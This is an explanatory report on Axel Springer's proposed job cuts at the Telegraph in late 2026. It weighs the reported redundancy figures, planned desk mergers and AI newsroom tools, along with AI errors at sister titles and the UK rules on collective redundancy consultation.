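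Hulshoff Pol was more specific about new sources of revenue, saying the Telegraph's "next chapter" would depend on "video, audio, puzzles, events, B2B, licensing, commerce and new products", according to the Guardian's report of the memo. B2B means selling to businesses instead of individual readers, and licensing means charging others to reuse the Telegraph's material. The Telegraph already sells a puzzles app, so not everything on the list is new.

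The New World said the list made the earlier rumours about price comparison sites and healthcare more credible. Price comparison would fit under commerce, but healthcare could only fit under "new products", which could mean almost anything. Commerce is also risky. Axel Springer's Business Insider gave up most of its commerce business in 2025 because that business depended on search traffic. The Telegraph could try to sell to its subscribers and newsletter readers instead, but Hulshoff Pol did not explain in the published passages how the new business would find customers.

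The Telegraph also wants more readers outside the UK, "particularly in foreign affairs, defence and business". Evans told staff at the Friday meeting that "we will look to expand into overseas markets", The National reports. ExtraDienst lists the US as a target market, which matches Axel Springer's promises in March and June.

The published passages don't include a budget for this expansion or the number of new jobs, so it is impossible to tell whether TMG plans to shrink overall or to replace some of the departing staff with people who have different skills.

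### How many jobs

Bloomberg reported that the email to staff did not give the number of cuts. Two estimates from unnamed sources came out on 23 October. The Guardian's sources inside the company expected up to 100 people to lose their jobs. Lauer and Tabahriti's one source expected TMG to cut about 15% of its staff across all departments, including those outside the newsroom.

The first figure appears in far more articles but is not much better supported, because ABC Color and To Thema Online both credit it to the Guardian and others give no separate source. Several outlets also turned "up to 100", an upper limit, into "roughly 100" or simply 100. The summaries disagree on what the Guardian counted. ABC Color describes how many people were expected to lose their jobs, while To Thema Online refers to people who had already heard that they would be dismissed. These numbers can differ, because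 an employer may put more people at risk than it finally dismisses.

Comparing the two figures requires TMG's headcount. Lauer and Tabahriti give about 900 for 2024, citing earlier information. By that count, 100 jobs would be 11% of the staff, and a 15% cut would mean 135 jobs. But the annual accounts show an average of 1,229 employees in 2024 and 1,286 in 2025. The figure of 900 may leave out part of the group, but its origin is unclear. The table shows how the choice of headcount affects the comparison.

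| Number of staff used | 100 jobs as a share | 15% as a number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| About 900, the total given by Reuters for 2024 | 11% | 135 |
| 1,286, the average for the whole group in 2025 | 8% | 193 |
| 861, the average in editorial and production in 2025 | 12% | 129 |

The accounts are the better source for the size of the whole group, although they give an average for 2025 rather than a count for October 2026. If the Reuters source meant 15% of everyone in those accounts, the cuts would be almost twice the figure in most headlines. For 100 jobs to be 15% of the staff, TMG would have to employ about 670 people, far fewer than any published total.

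The two figures may differ because they cover different groups. On 10 October the Guardian wrote only about editorial jobs. If its later figure of up to 100 also referred mainly to journalists, cuts in advertising, technology and administration would add to that total. The New World treats all 100 as journalists, but TheWrap notes that it is unclear how many of the jobs are in the newsroom.

According to the accounts, about two-thirds of TMG's employees work in editorial and production, which allows a rough check of the reported totals. If the company spread the cuts evenly, a total of 135 would mean about 90 in editorial and production and about 45 elsewhere. That fits the Guardian's original range of 50 to 100 editorial jobs and most of the reports, but it depends on the doubtful total of 900 staff. A total of 100 would mean about 67 cuts in editorial and production, which fits the Guardian's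 range just as well. A total of 193 would mean about 129, well above the range.

The difference also affects how the cuts compare with recent hiring. Cutting 100 jobs from the 2025 average would leave TMG with 1,186 employees, slightly fewer than in 2023, when the sale began, and would roughly undo two years of growth. Cutting 193 would leave it with 1,093, about 100 fewer than in 2023.

The best-supported total is around 100 job cuts, but it is uncertain, especially for departments outside the newsroom. The 15% figure comes from one person and could be a target or a rounded estimate, though it is the only published figure that explicitly covers the whole company.

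### Which desks and which teams

The Guardian's sources expected the heaviest losses in culture and sport. Guido Fawkes, a political news and gossip website, also reported cuts on the fashion desk and said the politics team was less affected, according to Press Gazette. The New World also names culture, fashion and sport. ExtraDienst says the cuts reach other parts of the company too, which agrees with the Reuters source. There are no figures for individual desks.

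The reported distribution of cuts broadly matches the plan for growth abroad. Management named foreign affairs, defence and business as the subjects that should attract foreign readers, and none of these is among the desks reported to be hit hardest. Even so, the people said to be leaving include a senior editor for defence and foreign affairs, according to The New World.

TMG also plans to merge some of its editorial teams, but reports differ on how. According to Bloomberg's account in The National, Evans told Friday's meeting that comment would merge with analysis, and features with lifestyle. The New World reports that the comment team is "said to be merged with the broader features and lifestyle desk" and doesn't mention analysis.

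Bloomberg's version is more reliable because it is based on what the editor told staff. newmoney and ExtraDienst also describe two separate mergers, but newmoney was retelling Bloomberg's story, so its account is not independent evidence. The New World's version appeared three days later in a diary column and cites no named source. It may come from a misreading, since some summaries list comment, analysis, features and lifestyle in one sentence without making clear which team joins which.

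The mergers are also the most concrete example of the "simpler" organisation in the memo. A merged desk may need only one head and fewer people to commission and edit articles, so some redundancies could be among editors rather than writers. Neither Evans nor Hulshoff Pol is reported to have said how many jobs the mergers would cut.

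## What management means by an AI-powered Telegraph

The Telegraph's managers have said what they want AI to achieve, but they have not published a list of tools, a budget or an account of whose work the software would do. In October they told staff that the company would use AI, data and technology to "reinvent the reader experience", Press Gazette reported. That describes what subscribers will see, and is as consistent with a better app from the same newsroom as with a smaller newsroom.

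The company gave a second clue in November, when it appointed Matthew Bayley as a deputy editor. Bayley, who previously ran audio and visual content, now oversees most of the large desks, including News, Business, Sport and Comment, according to ResponseSource's *Matthew Bayley selected as deputy editor of the Telegraph*. He focuses on new formats for readers. The other deputy editor, Catherine Bentley-Gouldstone, will continue to lead the "adoption of AI in the newsroom and the newspaper operation", the company told Press Gazette. So the AI plan also covers how staff produce the journalism. "Newspaper operation" probably means putting together the printed paper, since the company mentions the newsroom separately.

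The Telegraph could get new AI tools quickly, though management has published little about them. The Daily Mail's publisher, dmg media, can add an AI agent to its newsroom system in hours rather than days, according to *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (Henriksson, 2026). An agent is an AI program that carries out a particular task and can pass the result to a person or another program.

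### Tools and rules from before the takeover

The Telegraph was using generative AI long before Axel Springer bought it. In March 2024 it set out to launch 12 significant uses of AI in 12 months. Dylan Jacques, then director of technology, reported on its progress that November on Press Gazette's podcast *Generative AI in the newsroom at The Telegraph* (2024). Tobitt's *Telegraph is launching an AI-driven newsroom tool every month* describes the podcast in detail.

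An internal service called Pulse AI gave staff the tools in one place. One tool wrote headlines for search engines, and another suggested changes for American readers, such as a short explanation of Remembrance Sunday. Journalists could search the Telegraph's archive for background and old quotations. A data assistant answered questions such as how many subscriptions the paper had sold the day before. About six people worked on generative AI, using products from many suppliers.

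Jacques judged the tools mainly by whether readers did more on the site, because he expected subscriptions to follow. He did not present them as a way to cut staff costs. Under the previous management, the Telegraph's newsroom grew while it adopted AI. The tools may still have saved time that TMG spent on more journalism.

It is unclear which of these tools are still in use. In Modern CTO's interview *How The Telegraph is Redefining the News with AI*, which seems to date from late 2025, Jacques said that launching 12 things had left the team with 12 things to manage, and that the team had to be disciplined about turning some off.

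Jacques also described the rules he worked by. He said The Telegraph should not publish an "automated unchecked feed" from a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The paper tried to keep a person involved, and he assumed it was responsible for whatever it published. He doubted that it should be in the business of "mass-produced AI output" at all. Jacques was speaking as a technology manager, and the paper's editorial rules may be stricter or more detailed.

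In 2024 the Telegraph also put a disclaimer on its AI summaries of articles. Döpfner told Axel Springer's employees in July 2025 that articles needed no note about help from AI. Readers may therefore be able to tell from the disclaimers whether the new owner has changed the Telegraph's practice.

### From the interview to the printed page

Reporters often record their interviews and use speech-recognition software, trained on recordings and their transcripts, to turn them into text. They then check the quotations against the audio. Digiday's *Publishers apply AI to streamline tasks and improve audience experience* found that 53% of 40 publishing professionals worked for companies that used AI to transcribe speech. Jacques did not list transcription among the Telegraph's tools, but it is so common that some of the paper's reporters probably use it.

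Archive search can work by meaning instead of keywords. The software converts each article into numbers that represent its content, then matches a question to articles on the same subject even if they use different words. The Independent has done this with 40 years of its own journalism, according to Press Gazette's *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis*. Its AI agent shows journalists what the paper has written before and offers extra context, which they can accept or refuse. The Telegraph's archive tool has a similar purpose, but Jacques did not explain how it searches.

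AI can also search documents for news. At Reach, which publishes the Mirror and many local titles, a tool searched a 35-page planning document about the demolition of a mill. It found a line on page 33 saying that a café would be demolished too, and drafted ten paragraphs that opened with the café. A reporter still has to find out whether the plan is correct and what the café's owner thinks of it.

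Publishers disagree most about drafting. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from its instructions and the material it is given. It can therefore turn a press release into a competent news item in seconds, but it can also add information that is not in the release. The news agency PA Media refuses to generate its news copy this way. Reuters uses AI to draft headlines and up to three opening paragraphs from company announcements, and a person checks the drafts before they go out (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*).

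Business Insider has gone further with AI than the Telegraph is known to have. In late 2025 it began a month-long trial of AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". Human editors oversaw the stories, which included obituaries of chief executives, short political items and lottery jackpots. Heller, the editor-in-chief, told TheWrap (*After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*) that extra reporting would not add much to these stories, and that AI could not go to events or build trust with people.

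The union objected, and Döpfner visited the newsroom soon afterwards. He told staff that AI did replace jobs "here and there", according to NewsGuild's *Business Insider attempts AI reporter, human journalists push back*. He had taken a different view in about 2018, when Axel Springer was using automated reports to cover more lower-league German football matches. Arab News' *'Robo-journalism' no threat to journalist jobs, says Axel Springer CEO* quotes him as saying that this did not kill existing journalists' jobs. He was probably right at the time. The company had 2,867 journalists in 2017, only 21 fewer than the year before, and the software covered matches that might otherwise have had no report. Lottery results and short political items are different, because news sites already pay people to write them.

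The most complete plan for automated news comes from outside Axel Springer and goes far beyond anything the Telegraph has announced. According to Tobitt, in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, the Belgian publisher Mediahuis is testing a chain of AI agents. One chooses a story, another writes it, and others find pictures and check it for legal problems and factual errors. A person then reviews and publishes the result. Mediahuis says it wants its 2,000 journalists to spend more time on original work.

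In editing, a language model can suggest a headline, correct grammar or point out a phrase that foreign readers won't understand, and an editor decides what to accept. The Telegraph had tools for some of this in 2024. Liz John of the Financial Times told ResponseSource that AI checks there now happen while the writer is working instead of in a separate step afterwards. This moves some checking from editors to writers, so a newspaper could need fewer editors even if the software never fully replaces one.

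Axel Springer's clearest case of automation is the layout of Die Welt. Traditionally, a designer arranges the page and an editor cuts the articles to fit. At Welt, a program called SmartPaper arranges the finished digital articles according to fixed design rules. If an article still does not fit, the AI shortens it and marks the changes in colour. Editors can step in at any time but rarely do, according to InterRed's *DIE WELT* (2026). InterRed sells the software, so its account is not neutral, but it quotes Andy Kalies, the Axel Springer manager responsible for the system, who says it makes print production "noticeably more efficient". Neither InterRed nor Kalies gives the number of jobs involved.

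Axel Springer predicted in 2023 that AI would soon lay out whole newspapers, and AI now largely lays out Welt. The Telegraph's rivals The Times and The Sunday Times have chosen the same software, according to ExtraDienst's *Times setzt auf KI für Printproduktion*. Print still brings in more than half of the Telegraph's revenue, so the paper will need newspaper pages for years, and Axel Springer already has a system that produces them. If Bentley-Gouldstone's "newspaper operation" means print production, SmartPaper or something like it is an obvious candidate, although management has not announced such a purchase.

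### From the page to the reader

The Telegraph's own experiments have mostly used AI after an article is finished. Jacques said AI summaries at the top of newsletters raised the share of readers who clicked through by 20%. Journalists still wrote some of the summaries, but once each subscriber received a different selection of articles, they could not write a separate summary for everyone, as AI can.

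Summaries above articles had a more mixed effect. Readers spent less time on the article but looked at more pages per visit. Jacques was fairly confident about this difference because the Telegraph had shown summaries to some readers and not to others. It is unclear whether this helps a newspaper that depends on subscriptions. A reader who gets the point from three lines may come back more often, or may start to doubt that they need a subscription. Jacques said there had been a lot of internal debate about it.

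To catch invented facts, the Telegraph had software compare each summary with its source articles. If the summary contained something the articles did not, the system gave it a higher risk rating and might leave it out. This is a sensible check for additions, but it can't catch mistakes in the original articles or misleading omissions.

Audio and translation are more closely related to the plan for growth abroad. In 2024 the Telegraph was considering AI translation of its podcast Ukraine: The Latest, which has many Ukrainian and Russian listeners. Such systems translate the presenters' words and speak them in an artificial voice. Jacques said the newer ones kept much of the presenters' own voices and rhythm, and that the Telegraph could never have hired presenters in all those languages. Other publishers, including The New York Times, use artificial voices to read articles aloud.

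"Reinventing the reader experience" most likely means personalisation. Recommendation software ranks new articles for each reader based on what that reader and similar readers have opened before. Editors can still choose the main stories and decide which articles the software may not move. In his later interview, Jacques imagined a Telegraph app with an agent that had extremely detailed knowledge of its reader, and his profile for the programme mentions work on personalisation "at scale across all products". The Telegraph had also considered a chatbot that would answer readers' questions from its archive. The appeal for the Telegraph is that people would get their AI answers from the newspaper they pay for instead of from Google.

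The last step is selling subscriptions. An AI-powered paywall like Business Insider's can estimate how likely a visitor is to subscribe and use that to time its payment request. Managers still set the prices and the limits. The Telegraph uses Quantum Metric to see where customers get stuck on its site, so engineers can fix the most costly problems first. It is unclear whether the Telegraph also lets AI choose subscription offers.

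### Selling journalism to AI companies

Axel Springer also earns money from AI by licensing its journalism. According to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, it became one of the first publishers to sign a deal with OpenAI in December 2023. The deal allowed OpenAI to use Axel Springer's content in ChatGPT and Axel Springer's titles to use OpenAI's technology. MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain* says the deal also covers training AI models. It is unclear how much OpenAI pays or whether the agreement extends to the Telegraph, which Axel Springer bought two and a half years later.

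The Independent's results give a rough idea of what such income could be worth. It earned 7% of its £55 million revenue from AI in 2025, or nearly £4 million, though that may include more than licensing. Its chief executive says the figure has since grown a lot. For the Telegraph, £4 million would be about 1.4% of revenue and less than half of the fall in its print revenue in 2025. A larger newspaper with a long archive might get more, especially as part of a group that negotiates together.

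Hulshoff Pol included licensing in October's list of new revenue sources, but Jacques had been wary of it. He thought that reaching people through a chatbot would put another company between a newspaper and its readers, and give readers less reason to trust what they read. That conflicts with the business's wish for "direct relationships" with its audiences. Licensing needs few staff and does not depend on how the newsroom uses AI, so the Telegraph could make a good deal of money from AI companies without automating any journalism.

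### What went wrong at sister titles

In March 2026 the German Press Council, the press's self-regulatory body, censured Business Insider's German site for a first-person essay in which a named woman appeared to describe working from home with a toddler as fulfilling but lonely. An AI had written it, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026). The council found a serious breach of the duty of care, and breaches of the duties to correct errors and to be truthful. The site had already deleted the essay.

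The German essay was probably a translation or adaptation of one that a fraudster had placed with Business Insider's American site, not an experiment by the newsroom. In April 2025 the American site published an essay by "Margaux Blanchard" with a headline that called remote work the best thing for her as a parent "but the worst as a person". It removed that essay and another by the same author in August, after Press Gazette asked about them (Tobitt, 2025, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*). Several publications had bought work from Blanchard, who does not seem to exist. The German headline is very similar to the American one, although the Press Council does not mention a connection.

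These were not isolated cases. Business Insider eventually took down about 40 suspect essays, according to Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers* (2025). Phoning the writers might have exposed the fraud, but that takes staff time. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) explains that the Press Council does not require publishers to label AI texts because it holds newsrooms responsible whatever tools they use.

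Politico's management, by contrast, published AI text without an editor. During the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024, Politico ran AI "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage. A second product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying professional subscribers and cited Politico's journalists as sources. The union's contract required 60 days' notice and good-faith negotiations before Politico introduced AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required human oversight and compliance with Politico's ethical standards when Politico used AI in newsgathering.

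The union first filed grievances in August 2024, and Politico used the summaries again for the debate on 1 October. The case went to a hearing in July 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*), and the arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November. He found that Politico had not given the notice or the opportunity to negotiate that the contract required. The summaries contained factual errors that nobody corrected, and the reports had "glaring errors" that the newsroom would not have accepted from its own staff. These details come from the union's account, NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico's management said it respected the decision.

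The two sides then negotiated a remedy, and in 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the same products would probably make fewer mistakes now, but the contract would still have required Politico to notify the union and have a person oversee the output. The contract does not apply to the Telegraph.

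A company that promises human checks may not carry them out well. Axel Springer said that people checked everything on Upday, its site that uses AI to rewrite other outlets' news. Kräher (2026), in *Springers KI-Schleuder „Upday“ will keine KI-Bilder mehr verwenden*, found good reason to doubt this claim. Upday had used exclusive material from the public broadcaster's news programme Tagesschau without credit, and Axel Springer took weeks to correct the articles after admitting the mistake. A story about Lionel Messi carried a photograph of another footballer for weeks, although a note said the text had been updated after a fact check. In August 2026 the company stopped using AI images on the site, some of which had shown invented views of real places. Upday has much less to lose than the Telegraph, whose readers pay for journalism they trust, so it may be a poor guide to the care Axel Springer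 would take at the newspaper.

### Which steps could remove jobs

The table sorts the steps by how they could affect existing jobs. These are possible effects, not ones the Telegraph has announced.

| Step | Known use at an Axel Springer title | Possible effect on existing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Print layout | Welt | Fewer designers and production editors |
| Editing and headlines | Telegraph | Fewer editors, if writers take on more checks |
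| Routine news drafts | Business Insider, Upday | Fewer writers of short news items |
| Answers to data questions | Telegraph | Less work for analysts |
| Transcription and archive search | Telegraph, for the archive | Small savings across many jobs |
| Newsletter and article summaries | Telegraph | Mostly a new product |
| Translated podcasts | Telegraph, under consideration in 2024 | New product |
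| Personalised selection and reader chatbot | Telegraph, planned or considered | Mostly new products |
| Subscription offers | Business Insider | New sales method, with little effect on the newsroom |

Print layout is the strongest candidate for job cuts because the software does nearly the whole task and the number of pages is fixed, so faster production means fewer people are needed. Cuts in editing and routine news are less certain because a publisher can use the time saved to produce more. The Independent says it has done this by automating tags and search descriptions and putting the resources into long investigations. Its chief executive says editors who use its AI tools are "six times more economically productive", but without knowing how he measured that, it is impossible to say how many editors another newspaper could cut.

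AI transcription saves each person a small amount of time. If it saved 800 people an hour a week each, the total would equal about 20 full-time jobs. But because that time would be spread across 800 people, the Telegraph would have to reorganise the work to turn it into redundancies, for example by merging desks.

The new products could create some work. Making a podcast available in Ukrainian doesn't eliminate any jobs at the Telegraph, and someone who knows Ukrainian should listen to it before it goes out.

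## The consultation, the departures and the critics, October to December 2026

The job cuts that Hulshoff Pol and Evans announced on 23 October were proposals, because a UK employer planning redundancies on this scale has to consult its staff first. By 5 December the Telegraph had lost one deputy editor to the Daily Mail and appointed another. There was still no public figure for how many people would lose their jobs.

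### How collective consultation works

The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires employers to consult when they propose at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, according to *When you must consult* by Acas, the public body that advises on employment law and workplace disputes. An establishment can be a whole company or a distinct part of it with its own workforce and equipment, so the Chelsea Magazine Company, for example, might count separately from the newspapers. That would hardly matter here, since the lowest estimate for editorial job cuts alone was 50.

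The rules depend on how many redundancies the employer proposes, including people who volunteer to go and people who move to another job in the company. If TMG proposed 110 redundancies but dismissed only 80 people, it would still have to follow the rules for 110. Freelancers and employees whose fixed-term contracts run out don't count.

GOV.UK, the government's website, sets out the procedure in *Making staff redundant*. In outline, the employer has to do five things:

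1. It notifies the Redundancy Payments Service, a government office, of its plans on a form called HR1. It can face an unlimited fine if it doesn't.
2. It consults the trade union or representatives whom the employees have elected. If there are no representatives, it consults the staff directly.
3. It gives them written details of the reasons for the redundancies, the number and categories of employees involved, how it will select people and how it will work out their redundancy pay.
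4. It discusses ways to avoid the redundancies, reduce their number or soften their effects, and answers requests for more information.
5. When the consultation is complete, it gives notice to the people it still intends to dismiss.

TMG would not confirm the number of redundancies to the Guardian, but it must give its staff or their representatives a number in writing, along with its reasons. They may therefore know more than the public about whether management expects software to take over any of the work, although the rules don't require an employer to mention AI specifically. The HR1 form is unlikely to settle the matter for outsiders, because the government's statistics count employers and jobs without naming companies.

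The employer must try to reach an agreement, but the two sides do not have to agree. Acas' *When to begin consultation* says the employer must be able to show that the talks were genuine. It must not decide on any redundancies beforehand. In October, The Guardian reported that some staff had heard on Thursday, a day before the formal consultation began, that they were "being fired". If managers used those words, they had apparently already decided. But the joint email, as described in The National's *UK Telegraph staff face cuts after Axel Springer takeover* (2026), referred to staff "at risk", the usual language for a proposal, and the managers who rang people on Thursday may have used it too.

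Hulshoff Pol's statement that the choices were "necessary" is less of a problem. An employer can be convinced that it needs to cut jobs and still consult properly, as long as it is willing to change its plan if staff propose a better one.

Employees can go to an employment tribunal if the employer starts the consultation late or doesn't hold one, according to GOV.UK's *Consultation*. The tribunal can then award each affected employee extra pay, called a protective award. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum from 90 to 180 days' pay. The change took effect on 6 April 2026, according to the Institute of Directors' guide *Collective redundancy changes, April 2026*. Acas's guidance still gives the old figure. Make UK's *Situation before reforms under the Employment Rights Act 2025* notes some uncertainty about redundancies already under way in April, but the Telegraph's consultation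 began more than six months later.

The pay used in the calculation is not capped, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, so the award rises with salary. Assuming a salary of £50,000 each, the maximum for 100 people would be about £2.5 million. That is nearly twice what TMG spent on redundancies in 2025, but about half a week's revenue. A tribunal can award less than the maximum. It considers how serious the employer's failure was and whether the employer took some of the required steps, according to the government's *Factsheet* on collective redundancy.

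No claim against TMG is publicly known. The procedure is common, with about 3,900 employers in Great Britain notifying the government of collective redundancies in the year to November 2025.

### The dates, and why 99 and 100 differ

A consultation has no fixed length, but the employer must wait a minimum period before the first dismissal, and that period depends on how many redundancies it proposes. The dates below assume that TMG's consultation began on Friday 23 October, the day the company said the formal process started.

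| | 20 to 99 proposed | 100 or more proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wait before the first dismissal | 30 days | 45 days |
| Deadline for notifying the government | 30 days before the first dismissal | 45 days before the first dismissal |
| Earliest date for the first dismissal | Sunday 22 November | Monday 7 December |
| Position on 5 December | Dismissals possible for 13 days | Two more days to wait |

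Proposing 100 redundancies rather than 99 therefore delays the earliest possible dismissals by 15 days. With 99, the first employees could have left in November, but with 100, TMG could not lawfully have dismissed anyone by 5 December, even if it had reached full agreement with staff representatives weeks earlier.

The published estimates don't show which column applies. "Up to 100" could mean 100 or fewer. The 15% cut that a source described to Lauer and Tabahriti would mean well over 100 jobs on any published figure for total staff, so the longer wait would apply.

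The longer period gives employees more time to propose alternatives and perhaps two more weeks on the payroll. Fifteen days' pay for 100 people on £50,000 would cost the company roughly £205,000. The reported number of job cuts came from insiders who were guessing at the total, and people tend to guess round numbers, so its closeness to the threshold does not show a motive.

Both dates are also the earliest possible. If TMG's employees had no representatives in October, they would have needed time to elect some before proper talks could begin. Consultations over large or complicated cuts often last longer than the minimum. Notice periods follow, and they can be long for people who have worked at a newspaper for decades, so some of those who lose their jobs may remain employees well into 2027. A lack of news about dismissals in early December is to be expected under either column, and doesn't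 suggest that management has dropped or reduced the plan.

The law will change again in 2027, when an employer will also have to consult if its redundancies across all its sites reach a new, higher threshold. Make UK expects the change in April. The new rule is meant for companies that spread cuts over many small workplaces, and would make little difference to a newspaper proposing dozens of redundancies in one newsroom.

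### Who is leaving

Robert Winnett, a deputy editor, is the most senior person to leave since the announcement, though his departure has not been reported as a redundancy. After 19 years at the Telegraph, he is becoming chief content editor of the Daily Mail, where he will help to "spearhead digital transformation", Press Gazette reports. Winnett worked on the 2009 investigation into MPs' expenses, one of the Telegraph's best-known stories, and later became political editor. The Washington Post named him as its next editor in 2024, but he never took up the post after critical coverage in the American press. DMGT, which owns the Daily Mail, had tried to buy the Telegraph before Axel Springer outbid it.

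The Telegraph immediately replaced Winnett with Matthew Bayley, who first joined the paper as news editor in 2007, left for Sky News in 2013 and returned two years later. He later oversaw the podcasts The Daily T and Ukraine: The Latest. He works alongside Bentley-Gouldstone, the deputy editor in charge of adopting AI.

Bayley's new job puts him in charge of much of the restructuring. His desks, as listed by ResponseSource, include features, lifestyle and comment, which are all due for mergers, and sport, where insiders expected some of the heaviest losses. Bayley made his name at the paper in podcasts and video, so having him run most of the desks that produce its written journalism fits the plan for new formats. No successor has been announced for his previous job. If TMG leaves it empty, the paper will have one senior editor fewer without having made anyone redundant. Employers often leave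 posts unfilled to reduce compulsory redundancies, and staff representatives can ask them to do so.

Only one article names other people who may be leaving. On 26 October The New World's diary column reported that four well-known writers were on their way out: the columnist Sherelle Jacobs, the former Brexit editor Dia Chakravarty, the assistant editor Philip Johnston, and the executive editor for defence and foreign affairs, Con Coughlin. The column cites no named source, and the Telegraph has not confirmed any of the departures. The New World also mentions a rumour about Allison Pearson, a columnist and podcaster it believes to be among the paper's best-paid writers. A former colleague quoted in the column doubted the rumour, saying everyone would already have heard.

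These reports also need care because TMG could not legally have made a final decision to make any of these people redundant three days into a consultation. They might have volunteered, or heard that their jobs were at risk. Any freelancers among them could lose their contracts without appearing in the redundancy figures.

The New World, which began in 2016 as The New European, a newspaper for opponents of Brexit, presented the four as hardline Brexiteers. That could suggest the new owner was removing a political faction, but the article offers no evidence of this. All four work, or have worked, in comment, politics or foreign affairs, and the comment team will no longer be separate anyway. Experienced columnists also tend to cost more than other journalists, so saving money would be reason enough for management to cut them. Coughlin's departure would be harder to reconcile with the plan for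 growth abroad. Management may want different people to cover defence and foreign affairs, or the report may be wrong.

### Staff and union reaction

Axel Springer started with considerable goodwill in the newsroom. In March, after employees had met their prospective owner, some described themselves as "optimistic" and "enthusiastic", according to MediaPost's *'Telegraph' Newsroom 'Cautiously Pleased' After Meeting New Owner Axel Springer* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. They thought Döpfner and his company cared about news, and called the deal "the best possible outcome". They were comparing it with the Emirati-backed bid, which journalists had fought, and with a sale to DMGT, which could have combined the Telegraph's business with its own large newspaper business.

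This helps to explain the shock in October, because staff had not expected the worst from this owner. But the Guardian had reported the plan for up to 100 editorial cuts two weeks earlier, and it also mentioned an internal staff consultation about the future of the business in the weeks before the announcement. That consultation seems to have been a general review, separate from the statutory talks. Many journalists must have known that cuts were likely by the time the email arrived, and the scale probably surprised them more than the cuts themselves.

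The National Union of Journalists (NUJ) said in a statement that it is engaging with the company's leadership on the scale and impact of the proposed cuts. The statement is milder than the reaction at Business Insider in 2025, when the union there accused Axel Springer of greed. The tone doesn't show that the NUJ accepts the plan, because a union that hopes to talk management out of some redundancies has reason to be polite during the consultation. It is unclear whether the NUJ is the recognised union for the Telegraph's journalists. If it is, TMG has a legal duty to consult it about cuts to their jobs. If not, TMG must consult elected representatives instead and can choose whether to listen to the NUJ.

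Telegraph staff have less say over the use of AI than their colleagues at Politico, whose contract gave them 60 days' notice of certain AI tools. A redundancy consultation covers the jobs that the employer proposes to cut. Employees can ask who or what will do the work afterwards, but they have no right to stop the company from introducing AI tools.

### Rusbridger's profile and the company's replies

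The most detailed criticism came on 3 December, when The New World published Alan Rusbridger's profile *Mathias Döpfner*. The profile is about 17,000 words long, and only a small part of it covers the cuts at the Telegraph. Rusbridger contrasts the cuts with Döpfner's promise to invest in the paper, and treats this as one of several cases in which Döpfner announced more than he delivered.

The other cases are mixed. In 2007 Axel Springer paid €510 million for a majority of PIN, a postal company that Döpfner expected to bring in a third of the group's revenue. PIN collapsed half a year later, and Axel Springer lost the money. Bild launched a television channel and scaled back its live programmes after little more than a year. Business Insider has lost about two-thirds of its visitors since 2021, partly because of changes at Google and Facebook. Axel Springer did invest in PIN and the television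 channel, so this record gives the Telegraph's staff more reason to fear that the promised investment will go into something that fails, or will stop early, than that it will never come.

Rusbridger also praises Döpfner as a visionary manager who took the company into digital publishing early and successfully, according to a summary by the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk (2026). Bild, which Hulshoff Pol ran before coming to London, is the best example.

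Rusbridger edited the Guardian, a rival of the Telegraph on the other side of politics, for 20 years, so he is not a neutral observer. Many of the people he spoke to would not give their names, and several said they feared retaliation. But his main point about the Telegraph doesn't depend on anonymous sources, because both the promise and the consultation are on the public record.

Management's answer to that point is essentially the memo of 23 October, in which Hulshoff Pol presented the reorganisation as a way to catch up after the long sale. On this view, the cuts and the investment are part of the same plan. A newspaper that wants American subscribers, more video and more events may need different staff, and it may be cheaper to make the change at once than to wait years for people to leave.

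The argument is reasonable, but so far only the redundancies can be checked, because they have a legal timetable and the investment still has no published budget. Katz describes the cuts as one of Axel Springer's first major moves at the paper. If the company had announced on the same day that it was hiring 50 reporters in New York and Washington, the charge that it broke its word would be much weaker. It could still announce such hiring, and five months of ownership is a short time to judge a plan for international growth.

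The profile also discusses the tax that Germany may have waived on Friede Springer's 2020 gift of shares to Döpfner, on condition that the company's average payroll does not fall over seven years. Rusbridger believes the Telegraph's wages probably count towards that average.

If all this is right, the condition gives Döpfner a reason to avoid job cuts. It applies to total wages over the whole period, which would end in 2027 if it began with the gift. Buying the Telegraph would have added nearly 1,300 people's wages for the last year or so, and each redundancy would reduce that slightly. But if 100 people on £50,000 left nine months before the end of the period, the total would fall by £3.75 million, a tiny amount beside seven years of wages at a group that publishes Bild, Welt, Politico and Business Insider. Even after the cuts, the Telegraph would add far more to the payroll than the redundancies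 took away.

The tax condition therefore does little to explain the cuts. It could better explain the purchase, especially as Axel Springer parted with its classified advertising business, and presumably that business's employees, partway through the seven years. But it isn't publicly known how the tax authorities treat that separation, or whether the waiver exists in this form. Axel Springer says tax considerations have never influenced its strategy, and its decision to cut jobs at the Telegraph before the period ends is at least consistent with that.

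Rusbridger's remaining criticism concerns Döpfner's power over what his titles publish. Former editors told him that Döpfner likes to find his own views in his papers, and seldom has to intervene because the newsrooms anticipate what he wants. A spokesperson replied that Döpfner does not interfere in day-to-day editorial decisions. Both accounts can be true, in which case a smaller comment desk under a new owner could become more cautious without anyone giving an order. It is too early to look for this in the Telegraph's pages, and Evans, who once led a revolt against a prospective owner, is still the editor.

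Döpfner does not seem to mind open disagreement with his staff. More than 120 employees protested this autumn against an Axel Springer award for Peter Thiel, the billionaire who helped put the news site Gawker out of business. Döpfner went ahead with the award and made fun of the petitions and posters in his speech at the ceremony. He was free to dismiss objections to an award, but in a redundancy consultation his managers in London have to consider what the staff propose and be able to show a tribunal that they did.

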